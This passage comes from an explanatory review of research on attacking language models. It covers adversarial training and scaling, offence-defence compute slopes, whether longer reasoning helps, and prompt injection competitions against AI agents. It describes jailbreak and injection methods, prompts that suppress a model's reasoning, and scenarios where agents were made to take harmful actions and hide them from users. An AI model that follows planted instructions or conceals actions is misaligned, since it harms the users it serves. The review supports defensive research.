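The summary of these results changed between versions of the paper. The 2024 abstract describes larger models as "modestly more robust on most tasks", but adds that the effect is unreliable. The 2025 abstract describes them as "not consistently more robust". The two statements are compatible, but the second gives developers less reason to hope that their next, larger model will be safer without further work.

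### Adding adversarial training

For adversarial training, Howe and colleagues used the loop described earlier, with 1,000 examples in each round. At first most came from the clean data, but from the fourth round on, 80% were attacked texts, chosen mainly from recent ones or ones the model still got badly wrong. The attacks also grew stronger each round, because the early ones soon stopped working. To use similar amounts of compute at every size, they gave the smallest model 60 rounds and the largest five.

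On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved, so the "robustness tax" that FAR.AI had described for image classifiers did not appear here.

Adversarial training improved robustness with far less compute than enlarging the model did. On IMDB, a fixed attack succeeded 99% of the time against one model and 15% of the time against a larger one pretrained with about thirty times as much compute. In another of the 2024 experiments, adversarial training reduced the attack success rate from 95% to 2% using less than 2% of the model's pretraining compute.

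Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But each round takes more compute on a larger model, so larger models needed more compute overall. Learning from fewer examples is an advantage when people have to write the attacks by hand, as in red teaming. If a program generates them, compute is the main expense, and a smaller model needs less of it to reach the same robustness. Models that started out more robust kept their lead during adversarial training but did not extend it.

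### Attacks the model has not trained on

Models of every size that had trained on the gradient-guided attack also resisted a longer run of the same attack and the weaker beam search. Training on the random baseline helped less. It cut the gradient-guided attack's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%, but larger models gained little. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models were making crude mistakes that training on a crude attack can correct, and that larger models already avoided these mistakes. FAR.AI's July 2024 post reported the opposite for the same two attacks, with clear benefits only for larger models, so this finding does not seem very stable.

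Changing the position of the attack had a clearer effect. During training, the attack string always came at the end of the text. When the researchers inserted it nine-tenths of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, no model of any size was reliably protected. They ran this last test only once per model because it takes much more compute.

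FAR.AI's post suggests that a larger model may learn a rule such as ignoring the last ten tokens if they look suspicious. A slightly broader version of that rule would catch a suspicious string near the end but not one at the beginning, whereas a person who had learned to ignore gibberish would ignore it anywhere.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested whether training against one attack protects against other, less similar attacks. One system they tested was a retriever, which finds passages relevant to a search query. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage wrongly raised its score 31.2% of the time. After training against gradient-guided word swaps, the figure was still 30.2%. Training on inserted sentences reduced it to 10.2%, but left the retriever about as vulnerable to word swaps as before.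 Combining four kinds of adversarial training reduced it to 10.4% and also made word swaps harder, without making the retriever worse at finding relevant passages. Developers can therefore defend against several known attacks at once, but they still won't know how the system will do against an attack they haven't thought of.

### The offence-defence slope

Howe and colleagues plotted attack compute against adversarial training compute for each model size, and every curve had a slope below one. The slopes were even lower when the attacker used a method or a position that the model had not trained on.

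If a curve is a straight line with slope *s*, the attacker's cost *A* depends on the defender's cost *D* as

$$A = k\,D^{\,s}$$

where *k* is a constant. Take *s* = 0.6 as an illustration. A defender who spends 32 times more forces the attacker to spend $32^{0.6}$ = 8 times more. A defender who spends 1,024 times more forces the attacker to spend only 64 times more, so the attack has become 16 times cheaper relative to the defence. From the other side, an attacker who doubles their budget forces the defender to spend about 3.2 times more to restore the old success rate.

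In absolute terms, an attack took orders of magnitude less compute than the adversarial training. But the plot compares the compute for attacking one text with the compute for all of the adversarial training. A spammer who needs a new string for every email has to run the attack each time, and at a 2% success rate has to attack about fifty emails to get one through, while the defender only has to train the model once.

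The abstracts changed here too, and more noticeably. In 2024 Howe and colleagues reported that attackers and defenders were about evenly matched in some settings, but concluded that adversarial training alone would not solve the problem even for larger models. In 2025 they reported that attackers had the advantage in every model they studied, but that defenders might gain the advantage in the long run.

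### Why larger models might still favour defence

Developers can switch to a larger model instead of continuing to train the same one. As models get larger, the curves move up and to the left on the plot, which means that an attacker needs more compute to overcome the same amount of adversarial training. Howe and colleagues argue that if this trend continues, attacks will eventually require more compute than defence, even though no single model's curve has a slope above one.

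Suppose a developer uses 1,000 units of compute to adversarially train a small model, and an attack on it then takes one unit. At a slope of 0.6, using 10,000 units on the same model would raise the compute needed for an attack to about four units. Suppose instead that the developer uses the 10,000 units on a model ten times larger, and an attack then takes twenty. The developer's compute has increased tenfold from the first case, and the attacker's twentyfold.

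These invented numbers also illustrate how long the defender could take to catch up. The attacker still uses only one five-hundredth as much compute as the defender. If each further tenfold increase in model size doubled that share, the two would use equal compute after about nine more increases, when the model would be a billion times larger. The real shift between curves could be faster or slower. Howe and colleagues' Pythia models span about three tenfold increases in size, and the largest had only five rounds of adversarial training, so the plot gives little basis for predicting when, or whether, the attacker would need as much compute as the defender.

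In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed the public data from the Pythia experiments, following a preregistered plan. The adversarial training compute needed to bring the attack success rate below 10% grew as $N^{0.60}$, where *N* is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. (This exponent is unrelated to the slope of 0.6 in the illustration.) A model 1,000 times larger would need about 63 times as much compute for its defence, or anywhere from 18 to 220 times given the interval.

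This fits the upward shift of the curves. As with image classifiers, the compute needed for an attack with a fixed number of steps grows in proportion to model size. A model 1,000 times larger would then require 1,000 times as much compute to attack but only 63 times as much to defend. This comparison leaves out pretraining compute, which also grew 1,000-fold across such a range because every Pythia model was trained on the same amount of text. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so pretraining compute usually grows faster than attack compute. Leaving it out is reasonable if the developer would have built the larger model anyway, but not if the developer enlarges the model to make it more robust.

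Canale does not claim that the exponent applies to AI assistants, and notes that the training recipe varied with model size. The data also come from classifiers tested against one family of attacks.

### Limits of the classifier experiments

Howe and colleagues chose classifiers because a wrong label is an unambiguous failure. Companies use such classifiers as content filters, so the results have some direct practical value. But a chatbot can fail in many more ways than a two-label filter, and an attacker who can rewrite the whole request or hold a long conversation has far more options than one who can only add a short string to a text.

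The experiments also tested only one defence. Developers can add separate models that screen inputs and outputs, rephrase a request before the main model reads it, or reject text that looks unnatural. Howe and colleagues checked the last idea on a small scale by measuring perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. The beam search raised the highest perplexity in only 2 of 21 texts, so a perplexity filter would have missed most of these attacks or blocked many harmless messages. They did not measure how a combination of defences would change the slope.

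A form of adversarial training that needs less compute could also change this. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) calls adversarial training of modern language models "computationally infeasible" at scale, because it means updating a very large number of parameters and repeatedly running the whole model to search for attacks. Its alternative disturbs the model's internal activations instead of searching for harmful text, and updates far fewer parameters. Howe and colleagues thought such methods might shift the slopes in their plot in the defender's favour, but nobody seems to have repeated the plot with one.

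Their compute figures also needed a correction, because a bug sometimes undercounted the operations in attacks on the 11.6-billion-parameter model when these ran on several processors. A fixed number of attack steps should take the same share of pretraining compute at every Pythia size, so the researchers rescaled that model's figures on Spam to match the others. The correction is sensible, but one of the most informative data points on the effect of size now rests partly on an assumption. For Qwen2.5, they had to estimate pretraining compute because Alibaba has not published how much text each model was trained on.

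### Generative models

Newer experiments on models that write free text suggest that the benefit of size depends on the attacker's method. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) attacked three Qwen2.5 models that had received the same kind of safety training. They measured the average compute an attacker needed before half of a set of harmful requests succeeded. The table gives their results in trillions of arithmetic operations.

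| Type of attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | Increase from smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided search | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 20 times |
| Rewriting by another language model | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 2.5 times |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 2.8 times |

The compute needed for the gradient-guided attack rose twentyfold, although much of that increase comes from running a model fourteen times larger at every step. The templates took the least compute on every model, and an attacker who chooses them needs only 2.8 times as much compute to attack the largest model as the smallest. Pretraining the largest model took about eight times as much compute as pretraining the smallest, based on Howe and colleagues' estimate of how much text the models were trained on.

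Success rates follow a similar pattern. Within ten attempts, the gradient-guided attack worked on 99% of requests for the smallest model and 73% for the largest, while the templates worked on 99% and 94%. Howe and colleagues used only attacks that append a string, so their results may overstate how much size protects against methods that need less compute.

Training after pretraining can matter more than size. Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, after each stage of its training. Before any safety training, the templates worked on every request within ten attempts. The success rate fell to 50% after the first stage, in which the model learned from example replies, but rose to 67% after training on people's preferences and to 90% after reinforcement learning. In another test, extra safety training on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model cut the success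 rate of the rewriting attack from 98% to 75% but raised that of the gradient-guided attack from 36% to 67%.

Comparisons across different model families are less informative. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models and found that attacks tended to succeed less often on larger ones, with a correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success rate. However, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about one time in eight. Attacks succeeded 62% of the time against Mistral, which has 7 billion parameters, but only 31% of the time against Llama 3.2, which has 3 billion.

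Some attacks work better on larger models. In a many-shot jailbreak, the attacker fills a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour for the model to continue. According to Canale's review of earlier work, the attack needs fewer examples to succeed on larger models. A likely reason is that larger models are better at learning from their prompts, an ability that developers want for other purposes. The same review also cites a study that found no relation between size and resistance to jailbreaks within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

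### Reward models

Size also does not consistently protect reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during RLHF. Tamber and colleagues tested three reward models from the same series, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The models' developers had trained them on 26 million pairs of replies but, as far as Tamber and colleagues knew, not against attacks. An attack succeeded if edits to a bad reply made it score higher than a good one.

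Crude edits such as typos and swapped words succeeded against the smallest reward model 86% of the time, the middle one 57% and the largest 84%. Gradient-guided word swaps succeeded 86%, 68% and 88% of the time, respectively. In a separate test, inserting an unrelated sentence into a good reply raised its score 0.5% of the time for the smallest model, 0.6% for the middle one and 2% for the largest. The largest model was built on an earlier version of Llama than the other two, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the most accurate reward model in a series is not necessarily the hardest to attack.

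Adversarial training led to a small but statistically significant improvement in a chatbot's replies. Tamber and colleagues trained one chatbot with a reward model that had undergone adversarial training and another with an ordinary reward model. A language model acting as judge preferred the first chatbot's replies in 46% of comparisons and the second's in 43%, with the rest tied.

Tamber and colleagues also showed that a weak test can exaggerate such gains. With a limited search, crude edits fooled an ordinary retriever 72% of the time and an adversarially trained one 9% of the time. When the search ran four times as long and considered more candidates at each step, the success rate rose to almost 100% against the ordinary retriever and 78% against the adversarially trained one.

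## Does more reasoning at the time of use buy robustness?

Developers can also strengthen a language model at the time of use by letting it reason for longer before it answers, much as a Go program can use more visits before it moves. A reasoning model writes a series of intermediate steps, called its reasoning chain, before its final answer. Developers can lengthen this chain without retraining the model.

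### OpenAI's experiments with o1

In January 2025 Zaremba and colleagues tested two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without adversarial training for the tasks in the study. For most attacks, they varied both the attacker's effort and how much the model reasoned, and plotted the attack success rate for each combination.

The simplest tests used arithmetic and harder mathematics problems. The prompt told the model to ignore everything inside a marked passage and solve the problem that followed. The attacker could write anything inside the passage except the mark that closed it, and tried to make the model answer 42, or one more than the correct answer, or seven times the correct answer.

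The measure of effort depended on the attack. For a many-shot attack, it was the length of a text full of examples with the wrong answer. For another, it was the number of attempts, up to 25, by a second language model that revised its text after each response from the target. A language model converts every token into a list of numbers before processing it. The most powerful attacker had white-box access and could set those numbers directly, using gradients to find the most damaging values.

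Longer many-shot attacks worked better, but at any fixed length the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. Instructions planted on web pages stopped working in most settings once the model reasoned enough. Reasoning also helped against the white-box attack on almost every task, but an attacker who controlled enough tokens still often succeeded.

One published reasoning chain shows how this can work. The marked passage contained a series of multiplication problems, each with the answer 42. The reasoning identified the pattern and raised the option of following it, but then returned to the instruction to ignore the passage and calculated that 66 × 53 is 3,498.

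Attack success sometimes rose before it fell. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the correct answer, the attack failed at the lowest levels of reasoning, worked more often at somewhat higher levels, and then worked less often as reasoning increased further. To obey, the model had to solve the problem and multiply the result by seven, and Zaremba and colleagues think it could not do this with very little reasoning. A small increase in reasoning can therefore make a model less safe, because the model may become able to follow the attacker's instruction before it can recognize that it should ignore it.

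### Why clear rules matter

Zaremba and colleagues expect reasoning to help a model apply a rule to unfamiliar cases. They do not expect it to meet the other three conditions for a safe answer, which are that the model can tell data from instructions, that there is a rule, and that the model knows the rule. The mathematics prompts met those three conditions by marking the untrusted passage and stating the rule.

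Requests for help with harmful acts are different because even human judges often disagree about which answers break the rules. The many-shot attack succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of these requests. When the researchers rephrased the requests in the past tense, the rate rose to as much as 25%, and more reasoning did not seem to lower it. The attacking language model did better, succeeding within a few attempts at every level of reasoning, usually by removing signs of bad intent and asking for general information.

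Zaremba and colleagues attribute much of this to the scoring. An automated grader compared the model's answer with the original harmful request, so a permissible answer to a harmless question could count as a successful attack. Their explanation is plausible, but it makes the result hard to interpret, because if researchers may call a rule ambiguous whenever reasoning fails to help, no failure can count as evidence against reasoning.

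One test partly resolves this worry. It used an internal set of requests governed by clear rules, and gave the attacker the same freedom to write any prompt. Attacks succeeded less often as the model reasoned more. The attacker's freedom alone therefore doesn't explain the poor results on harmful requests, and ambiguity in the rules for those requests is a better explanation.

More reasoning also helped on harmful requests. Zaremba and colleagues applied 35 known jailbreaks to 60 requests that violated OpenAI's policies, and scored the model on the worst tenth of its answers to each. The scores improved almost steadily with more reasoning. However, these attacks were fixed in advance, whereas the attacking language model could look for a loophole.

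Forty human attackers also tried to get o1-preview to break its content policies, without knowing how much it was reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. The increase was uneven, with averages of 16.8, 15.6 and 15.9 at the levels in between, and each average came from only 20 successful attacks. The researchers then tried the successful prompts at the other levels. Prompts that had succeeded at a different level worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest, with almost no decline across the top three levels.

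This is the closest the study comes to measuring the effort an attack takes, and that effort roughly doubled. Zaremba and colleagues did not fit an offence-defence slope, so we can't say whether the attacker's effort had to grow as fast as the model's reasoning.

### Attacks on the reasoning itself

If reasoning protects a model, an attacker may try to interfere with that reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason much less than usual, which made it easier to attack. The prompt worked less well on o1-preview. Developers can at least detect this attack, because it is easy to monitor for unusually short chains of reasoning.

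At every setting except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model had reasoned longest than in a typical case. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the model got stuck in unproductive loops, and that attackers could cause this deliberately. But the long reasoning may not have caused the failures, since a confusing attack might both lengthen the chain of reasoning and produce the wrong answer. Fortune (2025) reported a more severe case, in which researchers interfered with models' reasoning and attack success rose from 27% with minimal reasoning to 80% or more with extended chains.

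The o1 experiments also assumed that the attacker could not see the model's reasoning. Wu, Xiang and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (July 2025). They tested 12 openly available reasoning models, with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and gave each a reasoning budget of between 100 and 16,000 tokens. They made a model answer when it reached its limit, and added the word "Wait" to make it continue if it stopped early.

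When they judged only the final answers, their results resembled OpenAI's. QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba, ignored injected instructions about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. Its success rate at protecting a secret in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. The prompts in the injection test told the models not to follow instructions in the data, so the models had a clear rule to apply when reasoning. More reasoning made little difference on harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every reasoning length.

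The effect of longer reasoning reversed when forbidden material anywhere in the reasoning chain, rather than in the answer, counted as a failure. On prompt injection, the robustness of R1-Qwen-14B fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000. Its robustness fell by roughly 60 percentage points in the test with secrets, and the models lost between 20 and 40 points on harmful requests.

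Wu and colleagues explain this with a simple probability argument. Suppose that each token has at least a probability *p* of revealing something forbidden, whatever came before it. The probability that a chain of *L* tokens reveals something is then at least

$$1-(1-p)^L$$

If *p* were one in 10,000, for example, the probability would be about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The risk per token may vary in real models, but a longer chain still can't do better by this measure, because it includes everything in the shorter one.

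How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. If the goal is to extract a secret or dangerous instructions, the attack succeeds as soon as they appear in a chain that the attacker can read. But someone who plants an instruction in a document usually wants to change what the model finally does, so Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their injection result is less worrying. The o1 model that multiplied 66 by 53 had also repeated the attacker's text in its chain while working out that it should ignore that text.

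Hiding the chain does not remove the problem entirely. Many models can now call outside tools while they reason, so a mistake partway through can do damage before the final answer. Wu and colleagues simulated this with models that had no real tools. Phi-4-reasoning avoided an unsafe call in 100% of cases when limited to 100 tokens, but in only about 87% when limited to 8,000. Attackers can also sometimes extract hidden reasoning. In a public competition, participants did so at least ten times each for o1-preview and o1-mini, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

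### Images, and the value of earlier robustness

Reasoning helped least with images. Zaremba and colleagues tested an image-reading version of o1 on photographs that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack success rate fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning. That drop may overstate the gain in robustness, because any wrong label counted as a successful attack and reasoning also improved the model's accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

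McDonald and colleagues think reasoning failed here because the model had already misread the picture. Their example is an altered photograph of an American coot, a black water bird. LLaVA-v1.5, an open model with no adversarial training, described it as an abstract picture of a person swimming. The researchers gave that description to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked it to name the subject. Claude answered "seashore" whether it reasoned a little or a lot. Another model, with extensive adversarial training, described a black bird that was possibly a duck. Given that description, Claude answered "redshank" with little reasoning and "American coot", the correct answer, with more.

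One hypothesis is that inference-time compute adds more robustness when the parts of an attacked input resemble what the model saw in training. A model can often handle a new combination of familiar parts, but if an attack produces something entirely unfamiliar, the model may be unable to follow any instruction about it, however long it reasons. Adversarial training makes attacked images more familiar, so the models that are already most robust should gain the most from reasoning.

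To test this, they compared three versions of LLaVA. The original had no adversarial training. FARE-LLaVA's image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers for the language model, had been briefly trained against changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. Delta2-LLaVA's training on images used changes of up to 8/255 throughout. On four tests of describing pictures and answering questions about them, the original averaged 1.0 under attack, FARE-LLaVA 20.1 and Delta2-LLaVA 61.5.

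In one experiment, McDonald and colleagues gave the attacker white-box access and let it change each pixel by up to 64/255. They asked each model about an object's shape, colour or texture, and counted the steps the attacker needed to force a chosen wrong answer. They then told the model to trust a true sentence about the object over the picture, and repeated that sentence up to five times. In another experiment, the models labelled the altered photographs from the o1 test, either immediately or after up to 500 tokens of reasoning. The table gives both sets of results, with the figure for less compute first.

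| Model | Steps needed for the attack | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Accuracy on altered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 6.2 → 7.4 | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA | 6.7 → 9.2 | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 25.4 → 63.2 | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |

The number of steps fits the hypothesis well. With the extra compute, the attack took about 20% more steps against the original model and about two and a half times as many against the most robust one. FARE-LLaVA gained more with a limit of 16/255, which is closer to the changes it had trained on, going from 18.8 steps to 27.2, though these averages are imprecise. But repeating a true sentence is a crude substitute for reasoning, because it lengthens the prompt and partly gives away the answer.

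The photographs are weaker evidence that reasoning adds robustness than they first appear. McDonald and colleagues stress that only the two adversarially trained models gained a statistically significant amount on the altered pictures, but all three models also gained on the unaltered ones. Dividing accuracy on altered photographs by accuracy on unaltered ones shows how much of its ordinary accuracy each model kept under attack. The original LLaVA kept about 55% without reasoning and 54% with it, FARE-LLaVA kept 91% and 92%, and Delta2-LLaVA kept essentially all of it both times. Reasoning made the models better at recognising pictures, and the adversarially trained ones kept the full benefit under attack, but it did not noticeably reduce the attack's relative effect on any of them.

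Tests on the same photographs provided no evidence that size can replace adversarial training. Llama-3.2-Vision, with 90 billion parameters, labelled 27.0% of the altered pictures correctly without reasoning and 27.5% with it. Qwen-2.5-VL, with 72 billion parameters, labelled 13.0% correctly without reasoning and 18.0% with it.

McDonald and colleagues also tested InternVL 3.5, a model with 20 billion parameters built for long reasoning. Reasoning for thousands of tokens per picture barely improved its accuracy on the altered photographs. They then trained its image encoder to resist attacks, using a single machine with four processors, and the same increase in reasoning now improved accuracy significantly. One altered photograph showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The snout came up four times in the original model's reasoning, which concluded that there wasn't one, and 28 times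 in the retrained model's.

The hypothesis would be wrong if extra compute helped all models equally, or if the gains were unrelated to earlier robustness. A model without adversarial training that gained as much from reasoning as one with it, under the same strong attack, would be clear evidence against the hypothesis. McDonald and colleagues found some evidence against it themselves. Of the several versions of the InternVL encoder they trained, those trained against smaller changes started out more accurate on the altered photographs but gained less from reasoning. They suggest that training had already achieved most of the possible improvement. If so, gains from reasoning need some earlier robustness but don't keep growing with it.

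The white-box attack on o1 is also a problem for the hypothesis. It used lists of numbers unlike those that represent any real word, and reasoning still helped on nearly every task. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the surrounding text was familiar enough for the model to follow the instructions in it. That defense will be easy to make until someone measures familiarity separately from the results it is supposed to explain.

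### Reasoning models in 2026

Studies of newer models support the 2025 findings for clear rules and for images, but not a general claim that more reasoning makes a language model safer.

*Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on 48 simple browser tasks, such as comparing two numbers and clicking the right button. A comment on the page either stated a false result or gave the numbers a false meaning, which made 96 attacked pages. The model chose the attacker's answer on 34 of these pages with reasoning switched off and on 16 with low reasoning effort. When the prompt also told it to weigh the comment against the page's own records, those counts fell to 19 and 4.

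The low-effort reasoning chains averaged only about 30 tokens, so even a little reasoning can improve robustness a lot. Each response took about 1.8 seconds, compared with 0.16 seconds for a version of the same base model that decides without reasoning. The conditions favoured the defender, since every task had one right answer and the attacks were fixed in advance.

More reasoning can also help models refuse harmful requests, where the 2025 studies had found little benefit. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) studied requests whose harmful purpose is apparent only when the model combines information from different parts of a text. Models refused more often at higher reasoning effort, though they still gave some unsafe answers. They nearly always refused the same requests when these were stated openly, so the rule was clear and the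 difficulty was recognising that it applied. This is compatible with the earlier explanation.

The platform *RedPhys* (2026) produced the opposite result for prompt injection. It tested Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, on 400 cases with the same prompts and pictures at each reasoning setting. Injections succeeded 54.6% of the time with reasoning off and about 67% with it on. The o1 models also became easier to attack at first as they began to reason, but Qwen3.5-9B was already writing about 2,000 tokens per answer, so too little reasoning probably doesn't explain the increase. Success rates for three attacks on the pictures changed by about one percentage point or less, in line with the 2025 results for images.

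The evidence on pressure over several turns of conversation is also mixed. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, found that most of nine leading reasoning models held to their answers significantly better than ordinary models, but misleading suggestions still worked on all nine. The comparison was between different models, so differences in training may account for some of the advantage.

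The hardest tests of current models come from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. For the system card of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic published in September 2026, the security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on earlier Claude models and gave it 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Without extra safeguards, 3.61% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with reasoning off and 2.68% with it on. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the rate was slightly higher with reasoning on, at 0.3% compared with 0.15% with it off. With reasoning on, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded fell from 29 to 27 for Opus 5 and rose from 4 to 7 for Sonnet 5. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

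Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports a web browser test in which attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, had a success rate of 17.8% without reasoning and 31.5% with it. For Opus 5 the rates were 4.30% and 3.70%, but that comparison may not be valid, because Gray Swan later found that some of its earlier tests of Claude 5 models "without thinking" had left reasoning on. With reasoning on, the rate for Opus 5 was less than an eighth of the rate for Opus 4.8, a much larger difference than turning reasoning on or off made for either model.

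## Are more capable deployed models harder to attack?

Howe and colleagues compared models that differed in little except size. Deployed models also differ in training data, safety training and safeguards, and the developers of the leading ones seldom publish how large those models are. Researchers therefore usually compare attack success with scores on capability tests.

### A public competition on prompt injection

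*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition with 13 models. The models worked as agents, meaning they acted through tools instead of only writing replies. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 gave the agent tools for jobs such as handling email or home devices, 15 involved programming, and in 8 the agent operated a computer through screenshots.

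In each scenario, the agent had a harmless task, and the attacker controlled one piece of the material it would read. The attacker had to make the agent take a particular harmful action, and in nearly every scenario the agent's final reply also had to give the user no sign of it. In one scenario, the attacker had to make the agent mark an email about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

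The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Participants could see the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so they had an easier task than most real attackers. But they had only one turn in which to succeed.

The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main rounds, attackers succeeded at least once against Gemini in all 37 scenarios and against Opus in 13. Attackers kept succeeding against each model at a roughly constant rate, so further attempts would probably have produced more successes.

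Participants did not know which model they were attacking. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different people, and the number of attackers was not clearly related to the success rate. But participants chose their own targets, and a few skilled people produced many of the successes, so the models still faced uneven effort.

Dziemian and colleagues measured capability by scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. More capable models had slightly lower attack success rates (correlation −0.31, p = 0.3). If capability and attack success were unrelated, a sample of 13 models would show a correlation at least this strong about three times in ten.

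### What thirteen models can and cannot show

The correlation of −0.31 could easily be due to chance, but that doesn't show that capability makes no difference. With 13 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to +0.29, so the competition's results are compatible with a strong benefit from capability, no benefit, or a mild disadvantage. With so few models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.55 to reach the usual threshold for significance. Researchers would need about 80 models to reliably detect a true correlation of −0.31.

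The 13 models also provide less information than 13 unrelated ones would, because they came from only nine developers. Three were Claude models, and models from one developer tend to share data and safety training. Ten of the models had reasoning switched off during the competition, so their GPQA scores, which came from other sources, may overstate how capable they were when people attacked them.

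The competition shows that similar capability does not guarantee similar robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi K2. Part of Gemini's high rate came from scenarios with screenshots, which Kimi K2 could not attempt because it doesn't read images. Even without those scenarios, Gemini would have had the highest rate in the competition.

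The link between capability and robustness looked stronger within a single family. Among Anthropic's three models, the rate fell from 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, the least capable, to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was also more capable and more robust than Nova 1 Premier. These comparisons remove some of the differences between developers, but a developer may put more work into protecting its best model.

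Dziemian and colleagues later ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The attacks worked 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison favours the newer model, because people had developed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro but none against Gemini 3 Pro. However, the attacks developed against the older model made up at most about a seventh of the collection, and without them the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro would still be above 35%. Gemini 3 Pro therefore resisted these fixed attacks better, though how it would do against adaptive ones is unknown.

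Davies showed a similarly weak relation in his December 2025 talk, using data from a competition that the UK AI Security Institute ran with Gray Swan. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for 9.7% of the variation in robustness. The correlation of 0.31 reported by Dziemian and colleagues gives almost the same figure when squared, so Davies may have used the same data, and his result can't safely be counted as independent evidence.

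### Two other tests of agents

An earlier and much larger competition ran in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and attackers achieved every goal against every model. The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. With one attempt at each goal, these attacks achieved between 20% and 60% of the goals, depending on the model. Ten attempts at each were enough to achieve nearly all the goals against most models.

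More capable models again tended to resist attacks somewhat better, but with many exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, for example, had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates. The closest comparison to a test of size was between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which the paper describes as ten times larger and more capable. The two models differed far less in robustness.

The newest of these tests is *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026), which gave 19 models long computing jobs, such as fixing software or setting up a server, and hid instructions in material the models would come across as they worked. The 40 jobs and 56 kinds of attack produced 26,220 attacked runs without added defences, and the attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average.

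Among OpenAI's models, capability may be a poor guide to how well a model resists attack. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against GPT-5-Nano, a small version of GPT-5. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often mistook the planted instructions for a legitimate part of the job. It carried them out alongside the user's request, which it still completed in 94% of attacked runs.

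Among open models, the larger of two Llama models resisted attacks better than the smaller one, as did the larger of two Gemma models. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 32-billion-parameter model did worse than the 14-billion one: attacks succeeded 25.7% of the time, compared with 20.9%. The correlation between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, was −0.28. With this number of models, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about one time in four. The plot of this relationship omits GPT-5, one of the clearest exceptions to it.

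In all three studies, more capable models nevertheless tended to be harder to attack, which makes a small benefit from capability more plausible than any one study does alone. But such a benefit would be of limited use to someone choosing a model, because equally capable models differ so much in how hard they are to attack.

### When weakness looks like robustness

A model can withstand an attack because it recognises the planted instruction and ignores it. It can also withstand the attack because it never reads the instruction, or because it tries to obey and fails. Only the first is robustness, but all three lower the attack success rate. For attacks that require the model to do something, the rate is roughly

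attack success rate = share of attempts in which the model accepts the instruction × share of those in which it manages to carry it out.

Suppose a weak agent accepts 60% of planted instructions but can carry out only 10% of those it accepts, while a strong agent accepts 10% and can carry out 90% of those. The attack success rate is 6% for the weak agent and 9% for the strong one. The weak agent looks safer, although it accepts six times as many instructions.

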